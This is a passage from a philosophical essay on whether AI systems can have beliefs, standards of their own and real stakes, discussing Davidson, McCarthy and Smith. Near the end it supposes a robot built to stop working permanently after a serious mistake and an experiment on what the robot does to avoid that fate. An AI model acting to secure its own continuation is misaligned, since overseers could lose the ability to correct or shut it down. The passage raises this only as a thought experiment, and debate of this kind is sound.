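Researchers could also look inside the system. If it has one representation of how the shelf looks and another of what is on it, changing the first should alter its predictions about what other robots will see, and changing the second should alter what it tries to pick up. That result would make it less likely that the system was only repeating what people say about appearances.

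Failure on these tests would count against the claim that the system grasps its own fallibility. Success would be less conclusive, because a system that withdrew its false conclusions in the right way would satisfy Davidson's description of surprise without showing whether simpler systems have beliefs. McCarthy and Davidson could agree on how a thermostat works and everything it will ever do, yet still disagree about whether it believes the room is cold. They use different standards for "belief", and they couldn't choose between those standards by learning more about the thermostat.

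A similar dispute concerns whether a standard supplied by programmers can become the system's own. Researchers can find out where the standard came from, how the system applies it and whether the system can revise it. The remaining disagreement is about what "its own" requires.

Evidence can partly settle whether a system has the stakes Smith demands. The robot that refuses a reward for a false report behaves as if the truth matters to it. Its designers may have trained it to be honest, but people also learn honesty from others. Smith could insist that real stakes require something to lose, such as a body that can die. Engineers could then build a robot that permanently stops working if it makes a serious mistake. An experiment could show what the robot does to avoid that outcome, but a functionalist and a follower of Smith could accept every result and still disagree about whether the robot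 cares.
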